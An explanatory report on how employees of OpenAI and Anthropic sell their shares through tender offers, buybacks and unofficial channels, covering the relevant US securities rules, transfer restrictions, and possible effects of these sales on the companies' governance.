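# Secondary sales of employee shares in AI labs and their effect on governance

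## What employees of AI companies own and why it is hard to sell

In a secondary sale, a shareholder sells existing shares, and the money goes to the seller, not the company. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, many sellers are employees, because these companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights that can turn into shares. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had cashed out US$14 billion.

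Start-ups have paid employees in shares for decades. AI companies differ partly in the size of the sums and partly in their governance. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual arrangements for deciding who controls them, which are meant to protect the public. The terms on which employees can sell their shares may affect how well those arrangements work.

### Options, stock units and vesting

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's value on the day the option is granted. If an employee has an option at $2 and the share price later reaches $10, the employee can buy a $10 share for $2, a paper gain of $8. If the share never rises above $2, the option is worthless.

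A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to give an employee a share once certain conditions are met. The employee pays nothing for it, so it keeps some value even if the share price falls. For years, OpenAI instead gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs), which were rights to a share of future profits with a cap on the total return. The PPU arrangement ended with the company's recapitalisation in October 2025. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that employees, investors and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI now all hold regular equity.

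Employees own none of this on the day of the grant. It vests, or becomes theirs, over time. A common schedule in American technology companies lasts four years, with a quarter of the grant vesting after the first year and the rest in monthly or quarterly steps. Anyone who leaves early gives up whatever has not vested. Companies say openly that they use equity to keep staff. Cooley's *Executive compensation*, a law firm's sample wording for companies about to list, describes equity awards as "an important retention tool" for executives and other employees. Vested options can also discourage people from leaving, since those who leave often have only about 90 days to find the money to exercise them.

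### Shares without a market

An employee of a listed company can sell vested shares in seconds, at a public price, to a buyer they never meet, but an employee of a private company has no such market. US securities law limits the resale of shares that the company has not registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. The company's own contracts usually add further limits, such as requiring its consent to a sale. A private company also need not publish its accounts, so outsiders have little information about what the shares are worth beyond the price investors paid in the last funding round.

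Staff who want cash before a listing mainly get it through sales that the company organises, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, although some employees also sell in separate private deals.

How much of this still applies depends on the company. As of December 2026:

- Anthropic is public. Its Class A shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced, so its staff now have a market to sell into, subject to the terms of the listing.
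- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, a figure from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.
- OpenAI is still private. On 8 June it announced that it had confidentially submitted the draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. It added that "it may be a while", in a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

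OpenAI has since pushed back its IPO. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said there would be no IPO in 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI's Next Round*). In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, also reported talks on a private funding round of about $30 billion, at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion, partly as a cushion in case the IPO is delayed again. Company-run sales therefore remain the usual way for OpenAI's staff to sell their shares.

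### Who gets the money

A company raising money is different from an employee selling shares. Suppose a private company has 100 million shares and investors agree on a price of $10 per share, which values the company at $1 billion. An employee with 1 million shares owns 1% of it.

In a primary round, the company creates 10 million new shares and sells them to an investment fund. The company receives $100 million, which it can spend on chips and salaries. There are now 110 million shares, so the employee, who has sold nothing, owns about 0.91% of the company.

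In a secondary sale, the employee sells 200,000 existing shares to the same fund. The employee receives $2 million and the company receives nothing. The company still has 100 million shares, but 0.2% of it, with any votes attached, has passed from an employee to an outside investor.

Anthropic and its existing shareholders together sold 1.127 billion shares in the company's IPO, at $83 each. Anthropic sold about 1.103 billion of them and raised roughly $91.6 billion before fees. Existing holders sold the other 23.6 million for just under $2 billion, none of which went to the company.

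A buyback is a secondary sale in which the company buys the shares with its own cash, so no outside investor ends up with them. For employees, the result is much the same as selling to an outside investor. OpenAI reportedly bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In its earlier sales, it had brought in outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, 金融界 reported.

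### Why staff want to sell

Employees may want to sell for two reasons. First, they can owe tax before they have the money to pay it, because exercising an option or receiving a share may count as income even when the share can't yet be sold. Aspiriant, a wealth manager, warns in its guide *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026) that taxes may be among the largest costs of cashing out, and that options, RSUs and shares each raise different tax questions. Second, an employee's salary and most of their savings may depend on the same company.

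At Anthropic that concentration happened very fast. The company's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion a little over a year later (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). By the day of the listing, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, but the average is a poor guide to any one person's holdings because early employees received their grants at a small fraction of the later price.

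Once employees have held fully vested shares for some time, the company comes under pressure to let them sell, according to Javier Avalos, who runs Caplight, a provider of data on private markets. But when Anthropic held a sale for its employees earlier in 2026, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion in shares that investors reportedly wanted to buy. 金融界 suggests that some employees expected to do better after the IPO.

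### Who controls the companies

A company's governance is the set of rules and pressures that determine who makes the big decisions and who can reverse them. Formally, the board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 account of the company's design, that these mechanisms all push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first, and that this is a poor fit for a technology that may harm or benefit people who are neither owners nor customers.

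Both companies have therefore become public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic concedes that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public. Each company has tried to address this by having a separate body choose directors.

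OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since the recapitalisation, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special rights rather than the size of its stake, which was 26% when the recapitalisation closed. Microsoft then held about 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47%. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain's reading of the deal in its *November update*, the Foundation can also halt the release of a model on safety grounds. The *November update* adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but that its right to dismiss them is "non-exclusive", which implies that someone else can dismiss them too.

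This oversight may not be fully independent. Under the plan that OpenAI published in October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors would also sit on the board of the business, and a second was due to leave that board within a year and serve only on the Foundation's. The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the share price. Its stock and rights to further stock were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*.

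Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a nonprofit parent. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value, and its main power is to elect and remove a set number of directors. That number grew in stages, and the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its IPO, sets out share classes that give the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

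Anthropic deliberately let stockholders overrule the Trust, the company's most unusual safeguard. In 2023 it called the Trust an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions, under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. In a paper that Fortune (2026) covered before the listing, Anthropic's model is judged better overall than OpenAI's, but the investors' power to end the Trust's role is singled out as a key difference between them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

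Elsewhere, employees' power is mostly informal. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and those who do can take that knowledge to a competitor or start one. Employees also see things that the public, and sometimes the board, does not, and they can speak about them. Management has to take both possibilities into account. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman. They had no formal vote on the matter, but he was back within days.

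### Three ways that sales can affect governance

Employee share sales affect governance most directly through votes. When an employee sells a voting share, the buyer normally gets the vote, so heavy selling by staff could move voting power from people inside the company to investment firms. How much that matters depends on what shareholders can vote on. If a foundation or trust picks most of the directors, a buyer could acquire many shares and still have little say over the board.

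Sales can also give the company leverage over its staff. When the company runs the only practical sale, it can decide who takes part, so an employee with several million dollars in shares but little cash has a reason to stay on good terms with it. That could make employees more reluctant to criticise the company or resign. A completed sale has the opposite effect, because employees with cash are freer to do either.

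Finally, share sales can affect governance by changing employees' incentives. Staff who hold shares gain when the valuation rises, and they stand to lose if the company delays a profitable model because of safety concerns. Selling reduces that financial interest. A sale due in a few weeks may temporarily strengthen it, since the price, and perhaps the whole deal, depends on nothing going wrong before the money arrives. It is harder to predict what staff will do after they sell. Some may press harder for caution, while others may care less about what happens to the company, or leave it.

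## How a company-run share sale works

When a private company lets its staff sell shares, it usually does so through a tender offer, a time-limited offer to buy shares from many holders on the same terms. Employees decide by the deadline how many of their shares, if any, to put up for sale. They don't negotiate the price or look for a buyer.

OpenAI's late-2024 sale to SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, is a useful example because many of its terms became public. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported that SoftBank would pay $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of stock. About 400 current and former employees had until 24 December to decide whether to sell.

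### Agreeing on a price and finding buyers

The company first agrees on a price with one or more investors. News reports usually give that price as a valuation, which is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares. At OpenAI, $210 a share corresponded to a valuation of $157 billion, which implies roughly 750 million shares.

Large private companies tend to reuse the price from their latest primary round, or something close to it, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI reportedly buys back USD 7bln of employee shares in a tender*. SoftBank's price for OpenAI employees' shares matched that of the company's October 2024 funding round. In early February 2026, Anthropic was planning a staff sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion, the same as it was discussing with investors for a new round, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation*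 (2026). Reusing the price avoids a second negotiation. A staff sale also suits investors who want a bigger stake than the round gave them. SoftBank had reportedly put $500 million into OpenAI's October round, then offered to buy more than three times as much from the staff.

Two reports of the same sale can give different valuations and both be right. If the company from the earlier example, with 100 million shares at $10 each, issues 10 million new shares at the same price in a primary round, its valuation rises from $1 billion before the round (pre-money) to $1.1 billion after it (post-money), but a share still costs $10. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, so the $350 billion in reports of its staff sale and the $380 billion in reports of its funding round describe the same share price, as the figures in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn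 Valuation* show. OpenAI was worth $730 billion before it raised $122 billion in March 2026 and $852 billion afterwards.

Sometimes a staff sale is priced very differently from the funding round. In August 2025, OpenAI was still raising money at a valuation of $300 billion, and SoftBank had just bought $1 billion of staff shares at that valuation. But investors including SoftBank were already negotiating to buy about $6 billion more from staff at a valuation of $500 billion. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that talks on the smaller purchase had started earlier. If the number of shares stayed about the same, an employee who received $1 million in the smaller purchase could have got about $1.67 million for the same stock a few months later.

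A fixed price can also fall behind the market. Augment, a broker of private shares, argued in *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T* that Anthropic's staff were being offered far less than their shares fetched elsewhere. Augment has a commercial interest in trading outside tender offers, and prices in those small markets can be unreliable. But Augment was probably right that a $350 billion valuation was too low. By June 2026, as Wilson notes, investors had put new money into Anthropic at a valuation of $900 billion.

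### Deciding who can sell and how much

The company also decides who can take part, usually by setting a minimum length of service or a minimum age for the shares. Anthropic's 2026 sale was open to current and former staff with at least a year at the company. OpenAI required at least two years for its October 2025 sale.

In the SoftBank sale of 2024, sellers needed equity that OpenAI had granted more than two years earlier, and 400 people were eligible. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees at the time, so at most one in five could have sold, even if everyone eligible was current staff. The rule excluded nearly everyone who had joined after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Some of them were able to sell in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*.

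Former employees can qualify even if they now work for a competitor. Goldman pointed out that three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, appeared to meet the conditions for the SoftBank sale, since they had left OpenAI in 2021 and might still own shares. OpenAI had changed its rules in the June before the sale, after criticism that the old ones disadvantaged former staff.

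Early investors sometimes sell in these offers too, competing with employees for the buyers' money. OpenAI did not let its investors sell in the October 2025 offer.

Finally, the company can cap how much each person sells. The cap was $10 million in the SoftBank sale and $30 million in October 2025. A cap leaves more of the buyers' money for people with smaller holdings, and it stops the largest holders from selling everything at once.

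Even with a cap, a small group can receive much of the money. The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026) reports that more than 600 people sold shares in October 2025 and that 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. Those 75 together received $2.25 billion, about a third of the total. The other sellers averaged at most $8.3 million.

### The legal rules

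Eligible holders then receive the offer documents, which set out the price, the deadline and how to accept. In the United States, the offer has to comply with Regulation 14E, a set of rules under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Private companies' offers fall under it too, as freewritings.law's *Division of Corporation Finance Issues Exemptive Order for Certain Tender Offers* (2026) explains. The main requirements are:

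- **Time to decide.** The offer must normally stay open for at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. For SoftBank's offer to close on 24 December, it had to open in late November.
- **Prompt payment.** Once the offer ends, the buyer must promptly pay for the shares it accepts and return the rest.
- **No fraud.** Section 14(e) of the Act bans false or misleading statements about important facts in a tender offer, as well as manipulation. Section 10(b) bans fraud in securities trading more generally.

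The ban on misleading statements matters because employees may know very little about the company's finances. Even a researcher who knows a lot about the next model may not know that the chief executive is negotiating a funding round. Offer documents that left out that round could mislead staff about what their shares were worth.

A private company can leave some shareholders out of a tender offer or fill some people's orders first, as long as it respects its contracts and other laws. Tender offers for a listed company's shares generally have to meet two requirements that Regulation 14E doesn't contain: the offer must be open to every holder of that class of share and, if too many shares come in, the buyer must accept the same proportion from each seller.

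The SEC (2026) issued an order on 16 April that lets some tender offers close after 10 business days instead of 20. An offer for a private company's shares qualifies only if the buyer is the company or a wholly owned subsidiary and pays a fixed price entirely in cash. If the buyer changes the price or the number of shares it wants, it must generally notify holders by 9 a.m. Eastern time on the fifth business day before the offer closes. For any other important change, the deadline is 9 a.m. on the second business day before closing.

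Outside investors can't use this shorter period for a private company's shares. If Thrive and SoftBank repeated their October 2025 offer to OpenAI's staff today, they would still have to keep it open for 20 business days. A buyback like OpenAI's in August 2026 could close in 10 business days.

Brady, Breheny and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Allows Shortened Tender Offer Periods*, describe the SEC's order as a more flexible and streamlined way for private companies to let employees cash out. SEC staff supported it partly because it reduces exposure to market swings. That makes sense for AI companies, whose valuations can double in a few months. But employees may have only two weeks to get tax advice and make what could be the largest financial decision of their lives. The order also gives a company that wants a quick sale a reason to buy the shares itself.

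### What happens when staff offer too many shares

An offer is oversubscribed when employees want to sell more shares than the buyers have agreed to take. The simplest solution is to cut every order by the same proportion.

Suppose staff offer $6 billion of shares and the buyers want only $5 billion. The company fills five-sixths of each order. An employee who offered 10,000 shares at $210 sells 8,333 of them for about $1.75 million and keeps the other 1,667.

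The company can also give some sellers priority. Suppose current employees offered $4 billion of the $6 billion in shares and former employees offered $2 billion. If current employees come first, they sell everything they offered, which leaves $1 billion for former employees. That covers half of what they offered, so a former employee who offered 10,000 shares sells 5,000 for $1.05 million.

OpenAI used this kind of priority in the SoftBank sale. About $2 billion of stock was eligible, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. OpenAI guaranteed that current employees could sell up to the full $10 million each and that former employees could sell at least $2 million each, so any cut would have fallen on former employees. In the example above, the $2 million guarantee would have let the former employee sell nearly all 10,000 shares.

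Employees who expect their orders to be cut may offer more shares than they want to sell. Someone who hopes to sell 10,000 shares and expects the company to fill 5/6 of each order can offer 12,000. But if colleagues offer fewer shares than expected, the employee may end up selling all 12,000.

Staff sold less than they could have in the two biggest sales to outside investors, OpenAI's in October 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026. OpenAI raised the maximum size of its sale from $6 billion to $10.3 billion, but staff sold about two-thirds of the new maximum, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025).

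Ghaffary (2025) reported in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* that a person familiar with OpenAI's sale suggested the shortfall could be a sign of employees' confidence in the company. That may be true of some employees, but the 75 people who reached the $30 million limit may have wanted to sell more. The unsold $3.7 billion therefore probably isn't a very good measure of how many shares staff wanted to keep.

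### Payment and tax

After the deadline, the buyers pay, the sellers transfer their shares, and the company updates its list of shareholders. The sellers then have to work out how much tax they owe.

The tax can depend on how the sale price compares with the company's 409A valuation. This is an appraisal of common stock, the kind employees usually hold, that a private company must get for tax purposes if it issues stock options. The appraisal is often below the price in a funding round, partly because investors in a round usually buy preferred stock, which has extra rights, such as being paid first if someone buys the company for a low price.

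If staff sell shares above the appraised value in a sale arranged by their employer, the excess may be taxed as pay instead of as an investment gain. Suppose shares appraised at $150 sell for $210. An employee who has owned them for years pays capital gains tax on the increase up to $150, but the remaining $60 may be taxed as pay. The top federal rates are 37% for pay and 20% for long-term capital gains. At those rates, treating the $60 as pay costs the employee about $10 more per share, or $85,000 on the 8,333 shares in the earlier example, before payroll and state taxes.

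### When the company buys the shares itself

A buyback affects the company and its remaining shareholders differently from a sale to an outside investor.

In the earlier example, an employee sold 200,000 of a company's 100 million shares to a fund for $2 million, and the company's cash and share count stayed the same. If the company had bought and cancelled the shares instead, it would have had $2 million less cash and 99.8 million shares. Someone with 1 million shares would then own 1.002% of the company instead of 1%, without buying any more. Each share would still be worth about $10, because the company's value and the number of shares would both fall by the same proportion.

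Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI used its own cash for the August 2026 buyback. 李's *IPO前再套现* reports that CNBC also confirmed the sale and traced the plan to the March funding round. At a valuation of $852 billion, the $7 billion buyback covered about 0.8% of the company. If OpenAI cancelled the shares, a 20% stake would have risen to about 20.2%.

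OpenAI had considered a buyback before, in late 2024, when it wanted to buy employees' shares with some of the $6.6 billion it had just raised. In *Why OpenAI Shouldn't Buy Back Employee Shares*, Peers objected that investors in listed companies would never accept buybacks from a company losing cash, and saw no reason for private investors to be more lenient. In the sale that followed, SoftBank bought the shares instead.

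Peers has a point, since money that goes to employees can't pay for computing power. But $7 billion was only about 6% of what OpenAI raised in March 2026, and it may be worth spending that much to keep staff when competitors are offering some researchers pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It's less clear why OpenAI used its own cash when outside investors had been willing to pay in earlier sales. Possibly it was because investors have limited budgets too, and buying employees' shares may leave them with less to invest in the company later.

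A buyback also creates a conflict of interest, because a lower price saves the company money. The company has little reason to want a low price when investors buy the shares. The anti-fraud rules are particularly important in a buyback, since the company also usually knows more about its prospects than the employees who are selling.

### The sales so far

OpenAI's early sales are less well documented than its later ones. The Information reported that OpenAI completed a sale in 2023 that it had begun the previous autumn, alongside talks to raise billions from Microsoft. Investors bought employees' profit participation units, but The Information could not learn how much they spent. The next sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, was due in 2023, but the board crisis that November interrupted it, and it closed in February 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares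 at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) gives the valuation but not the size of the sale.

SoftBank's purchase in late 2024 totaled $1.5 billion, according to Sharecast News (2025), slightly less than the maximum Goldman reported. Wilson reports that Anthropic held its first buyback in May 2025, after investors had valued the company at $58 billion, excluding new investment. Its second staff sale had closed by 11 April 2026, when SightsIn Plus published *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026).

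| Company and date | Valuation | Amount sold | Buyers | Known limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | About $27 billion | Unknown | Outside investors | Unknown | The Information |
| OpenAI, February 2024 | $86 billion | Unknown | Led by Thrive Capital | Unknown | Bloomberg Law |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157 billion ($210 a share) | About $1.5 billion, from a maximum of $1.6 billion | SoftBank | $10 million each; equity granted over two years earlier | Goldman; Sharecast News |
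| OpenAI, by August 2025 | $300 billion | $1 billion | SoftBank | Unknown | Clark |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion, from a maximum of $10.3 billion | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price and others | $30 million each; two years at the company | Ghaffary; Yeni Şafak; Clark; Particle.news |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI (buyback) | Unknown | Calcalist |
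| Anthropic, May 2025 | $58 billion in the preceding round | Unknown | Anthropic (buyback) | Unknown | Wilson |
| Anthropic, February to April 2026 | $350 billion | Less than the $5 billion to $6 billion planned | Outside investors | One year at the company | Outlook Business; SightsIn Plus |

OpenAI's October 2025 sale valued the company at $500 billion, as Ghaffary, Yeni Şafak and Sharecast News all reported when the sale closed. Some later articles give the wrong figure. The Cryptonomist gives $852 billion, a valuation OpenAI didn't reach until March 2026. Particle.news gives about $400 billion, and Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Gain Substantial Wealth Through Recent Tender Offer*, gives about $150 billion.

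The mistake distorts estimates of how much of the company changed hands. Employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, or about 1.3% of OpenAI. The same amount would have been 4.4% of the company at a $150 billion valuation.

The $14 billion total for both companies also overstates what staff received, at least up to June 2026. The headline of Wilson's article attributes all of it to staff, but the article says the money went to "early employees and investors" over five years. More than $9 billion clearly went to employees, through at least eight OpenAI sales, some of which are missing from the table. The three OpenAI sales of known size before June 2026 add up to about $9.1 billion, so the missing ones were probably small.

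These are very large sums by the standards of private companies. Staff at private companies sold about $1.7 billion of shares in 2025, according to data Wilson cites from Carta, which manages share records for start-ups. That figure can't include OpenAI's October sale, which alone was nearly four times as large. With the August 2026 buyback, OpenAI's current and former employees have received more than $16 billion.

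## How transfer restrictions decide who may buy

Employees of a private AI company can rarely sell their shares to a buyer they find themselves unless the company agrees, even though such a buyer might pay more than the next tender offer. Most of the obstacles come from contracts between the company and its shareholders, and others come from US securities law.

### What happens when an employee finds a buyer

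Suppose an employee of a private company agrees to sell 10,000 shares to an investment fund at $210 each, or $2.1 million in total.

Most start-ups require the board's consent before an employee can transfer common stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). If the board refuses, the employee keeps the shares. Companies write this rule into their bylaws, the internal rules that bind stockholders, or into the agreement an employee signs when receiving a grant. Anthropic had it in its bylaws while it was private. OpenAI requires its written consent for any transfer, and its published warning (OpenAI, 2025) counts a pledge as a transfer, so its employees also need permission to use their shares as security for a loan.

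Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, a restriction that a company adopts after someone has acquired shares binds that person only if they accept it. A long-serving employee might therefore hold some shares that are easier to sell than a newer colleague's.

Many companies also have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares on the terms the employee has agreed with an outside buyer. The employee in the example would report the fund's offer, and the company would typically have about 30 days to match it. If it does, the employee still gets $2.1 million, but the company gets the shares instead of the fund. This makes outside buyers harder to find, because a fund may spend weeks on research and legal work and then lose the shares. The company also knows its own prospects better than the fund does, so it is most likely to match an offer when the price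 is low, leaving outsiders with the shares it thought too expensive.

Even if the company approves a sale, the Securities Act of 1933 requires the seller to register the shares with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Sellers usually rely on Rule 144, which the SEC's *Revision of Rule 144, Rule 145 and Form 144* describes as a safe harbor from the definition of an "underwriter", roughly someone who buys shares from a company to resell them to the public. If the company doesn't publish regular reports, an ordinary employee must generally have owned the shares for at least a year before selling under the rule. For stock options, the year starts when the employee exercises them and pays for the shares.

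Employees who haven't waited that long may be able to use Section 4(a)(7) of the Act, which Congress added in 2015. It allows private resales to accredited investors, who are mostly institutions and wealthy individuals, as long as nobody advertises the shares to the public. But the buyer must receive up-to-date information about the company, including its accounts, so a private company can block these resales by refusing to share them.

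A company that wants to stay private also has a reason to prefer one large buyer to many small ones. Under Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a company with more than $10 million in assets must start publishing regular financial reports once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who aren't accredited investors. Employees who received their shares as pay generally don't count, but the people who buy from them do. If the employee in the example sold to 50 individuals instead of one fund, the company would be 49 holders closer to the limit. Facebook listed in 2012 after passing the limit of 500 that then applied.

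### Ways round the restrictions

Because so few people can buy the shares directly, intermediaries sell interests linked to the shares. These interests take several forms, and in each the buyer depends on someone other than the company.

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is an entity set up to hold shares in one company, and investors buy interests in the SPV. The newsletter OnlyCFO explains that 50 investors in an SPV take up one line in the company's list of shareholders instead of 50. SPVs are common, and many work well for both the company and the investors. But if the company never approved the transfer of shares to the SPV, it may refuse to recognise the SPV as a shareholder. The investors then have a claim against the SPV or its manager, but not against the company.

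OnlyCFO is more worried about SPVs that buy into other SPVs, because each layer can charge its own fees. If someone invests $100,000 through three layers and each takes 5% upfront, only about $85,700 goes towards shares. The investor also has to trust three managers, and may have no way to check whether the last one owns any shares.

Some SPVs sign a contract with an approved shareholder, who keeps the shares and promises to pass on the gains. Axios calls these deals nearly impossible for companies to police, because the shareholder list doesn't change.

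A forward contract is a promise to deliver shares later, often after the company lists. Suppose an employee takes $200,000 today in return for a promise to hand over 1,000 shares after the listing. If the shares are then worth $600 each, the employee owes the buyer $600,000 of stock and has a strong reason not to deliver it. If the employee refuses, the buyer's only remedy may be to sue. The contract may also break the company's rules, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have named forward contracts among the deals they don't accept. Demand for early access continued until Anthropic's listing. Less than a week before it, *Anthropic Isn't Public Yet, but Access Already Comes With a Markup* (Lasmarias, 2026) reported that some investors were charging others a fee for access to shares they had yet to receive.

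PreStocks, a platform that issues tokens on the Solana blockchain, acquires shares through SPVs and sells tokens that are supposed to track the shares' value, according to CoinMarketCap's *Anthropic and OpenAI Warn Pre-IPO Token Structures Are Invalid*. A token holder has a claim on the platform, which has a claim on an SPV, which may or may not have a valid claim to shares. Buyers can be disappointed even when the company is going public and nobody is trying to evade its rules. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Crypto platform’s plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO* that several crypto platforms planned to offer tokens tied to shares in Anthropic's IPO, but Binance Wallet couldn't meet demand and promised its customers refunds and free tokens.

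Buyers can also lose money to the intermediary. In September 2026, the SEC accused Meyer Global Management, a New York fund adviser, and its owner of taking at least $1.27 million from funds tied to SpaceX and OpenAI. Investors allegedly received false account statements (InvestmentNews, *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors*, 2026). In a larger case, the platform Linqto sold more than $430 million of interests in private companies before going bankrupt. The SEC alleges that its two top officers deceived thousands of ordinary investors about prices and legal compliance (Romero, *SEC accuses Linqto chiefs of 'Wizard of Oz' investor deception*, 2026).

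### The warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2025 the trading app Robinhood launched crypto tokens linked to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had not approved any transfer of equity (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Investors About Robinhood’s Crypto Token Launch*). On 16 July it issued a general warning about unapproved sales of its shares, SPVs that hold them, tokens and forward contracts. It told buyers that if a seller is evading the rules, "the sale will not be recognized and carry no economic value to you."

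On the same page, OpenAI warns sellers that unapproved deals "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity", which suggests that an employee who sells without consent could lose the shares. It adds that buyers and sellers may be liable under securities law and that the sale may have to be reversed.

Anthropic published its own warning in February 2026 and made it much more pointed in May. On 12 May it named eight firms that it said were offering its shares without authorisation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026). Anthropic (2026) wrote that any transfer without board approval is "void and will not be recognized on our books and records." It banned SPVs from acquiring its stock and advised anyone offered even an indirect investment to "assume that it is invalid."

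The list included Forge and Hiive, two well-known marketplaces for private shares. Both told Axios that they handle only transfers the company has approved, and Forge asked Anthropic to remove its name. Anthropic later shortened the list, adding that removing a firm didn't mean Anthropic approved of the firm's investments. In mid-May, Anthropic was still warning that anyone selling its shares to the general public was probably either "engaged in fraud" or offering something that might be worthless (Quartz, 2026), but it later removed the reference to fraud from that sentence.

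A void transfer never took effect, while a voidable one stands until someone successfully challenges it. According to the crypto site Beluga, the crypto lawyer Gabriel Shapiro called "void" the most aggressive option under Delaware law because it could leave token buyers with little recourse except to pursue their sellers. But a company doesn't settle the matter by calling a transfer void, particularly if someone acquired the shares before the restriction existed. Axios expected little enforcement from Anthropic because a legal fight with many small investors could have delayed its IPO.

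The warnings lowered prices anyway. PreStocks' Anthropic token fell about 38% to $879 and its OpenAI token fell about 46% to $1,080, according to The Block's *Anthropic, OpenAI tokenized PreStocks on Solana plunge after unauthorized equity transfer warnings* (2026). About two months after its 11 May peak of $1,409.99, the Anthropic token was still trading 54% below that peak, according to CoinGecko's *Anthropic PreStocks*. Publicly traded funds that advertised indirect stakes in Anthropic also fell sharply, according to RealClearMarkets' *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (2026).

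The falls show that many token buyers hadn't taken the restrictions into account. The OpenAI token fell further than the Anthropic one, even though OpenAI's notice was ten months old by then and not new, as The Block described it. But the sums were small. After the fall, the Anthropic tokens were worth about $8.3 million in total and the OpenAI tokens about $2.2 million.

### Unofficial prices

By July 2026, unofficial trades implied that Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion, about a quarter more than its $965 billion valuation when it raised money in May. The figure for OpenAI was $908 billion, about 7% above its March valuation. Both estimates come from Caplight, a private-market data provider, as reported by Quartz (2026).

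Glen Anderson, who runs the broker Rainmaker Securities, confirmed that Anthropic shares were trading at a $1.2 trillion valuation but said trades were rare because there were almost no sellers. Some would-be buyers offered to swap their homes for stock. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, argued that the scarcity of sellers was pushing the price up without any new revenue or product to justify it.

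A valuation based on a few trades can be badly wrong. If a company has 100 million shares and one eager buyer pays $20 each for 1,000 of them, the implied valuation is $2 billion, although only $20,000 has changed hands. Nobody knows whether a second buyer would pay as much, or what the price would be if employees were free to sell 5 million shares. Investors who think the price is too high can't easily bet against it, so the most optimistic buyers strongly influence it.

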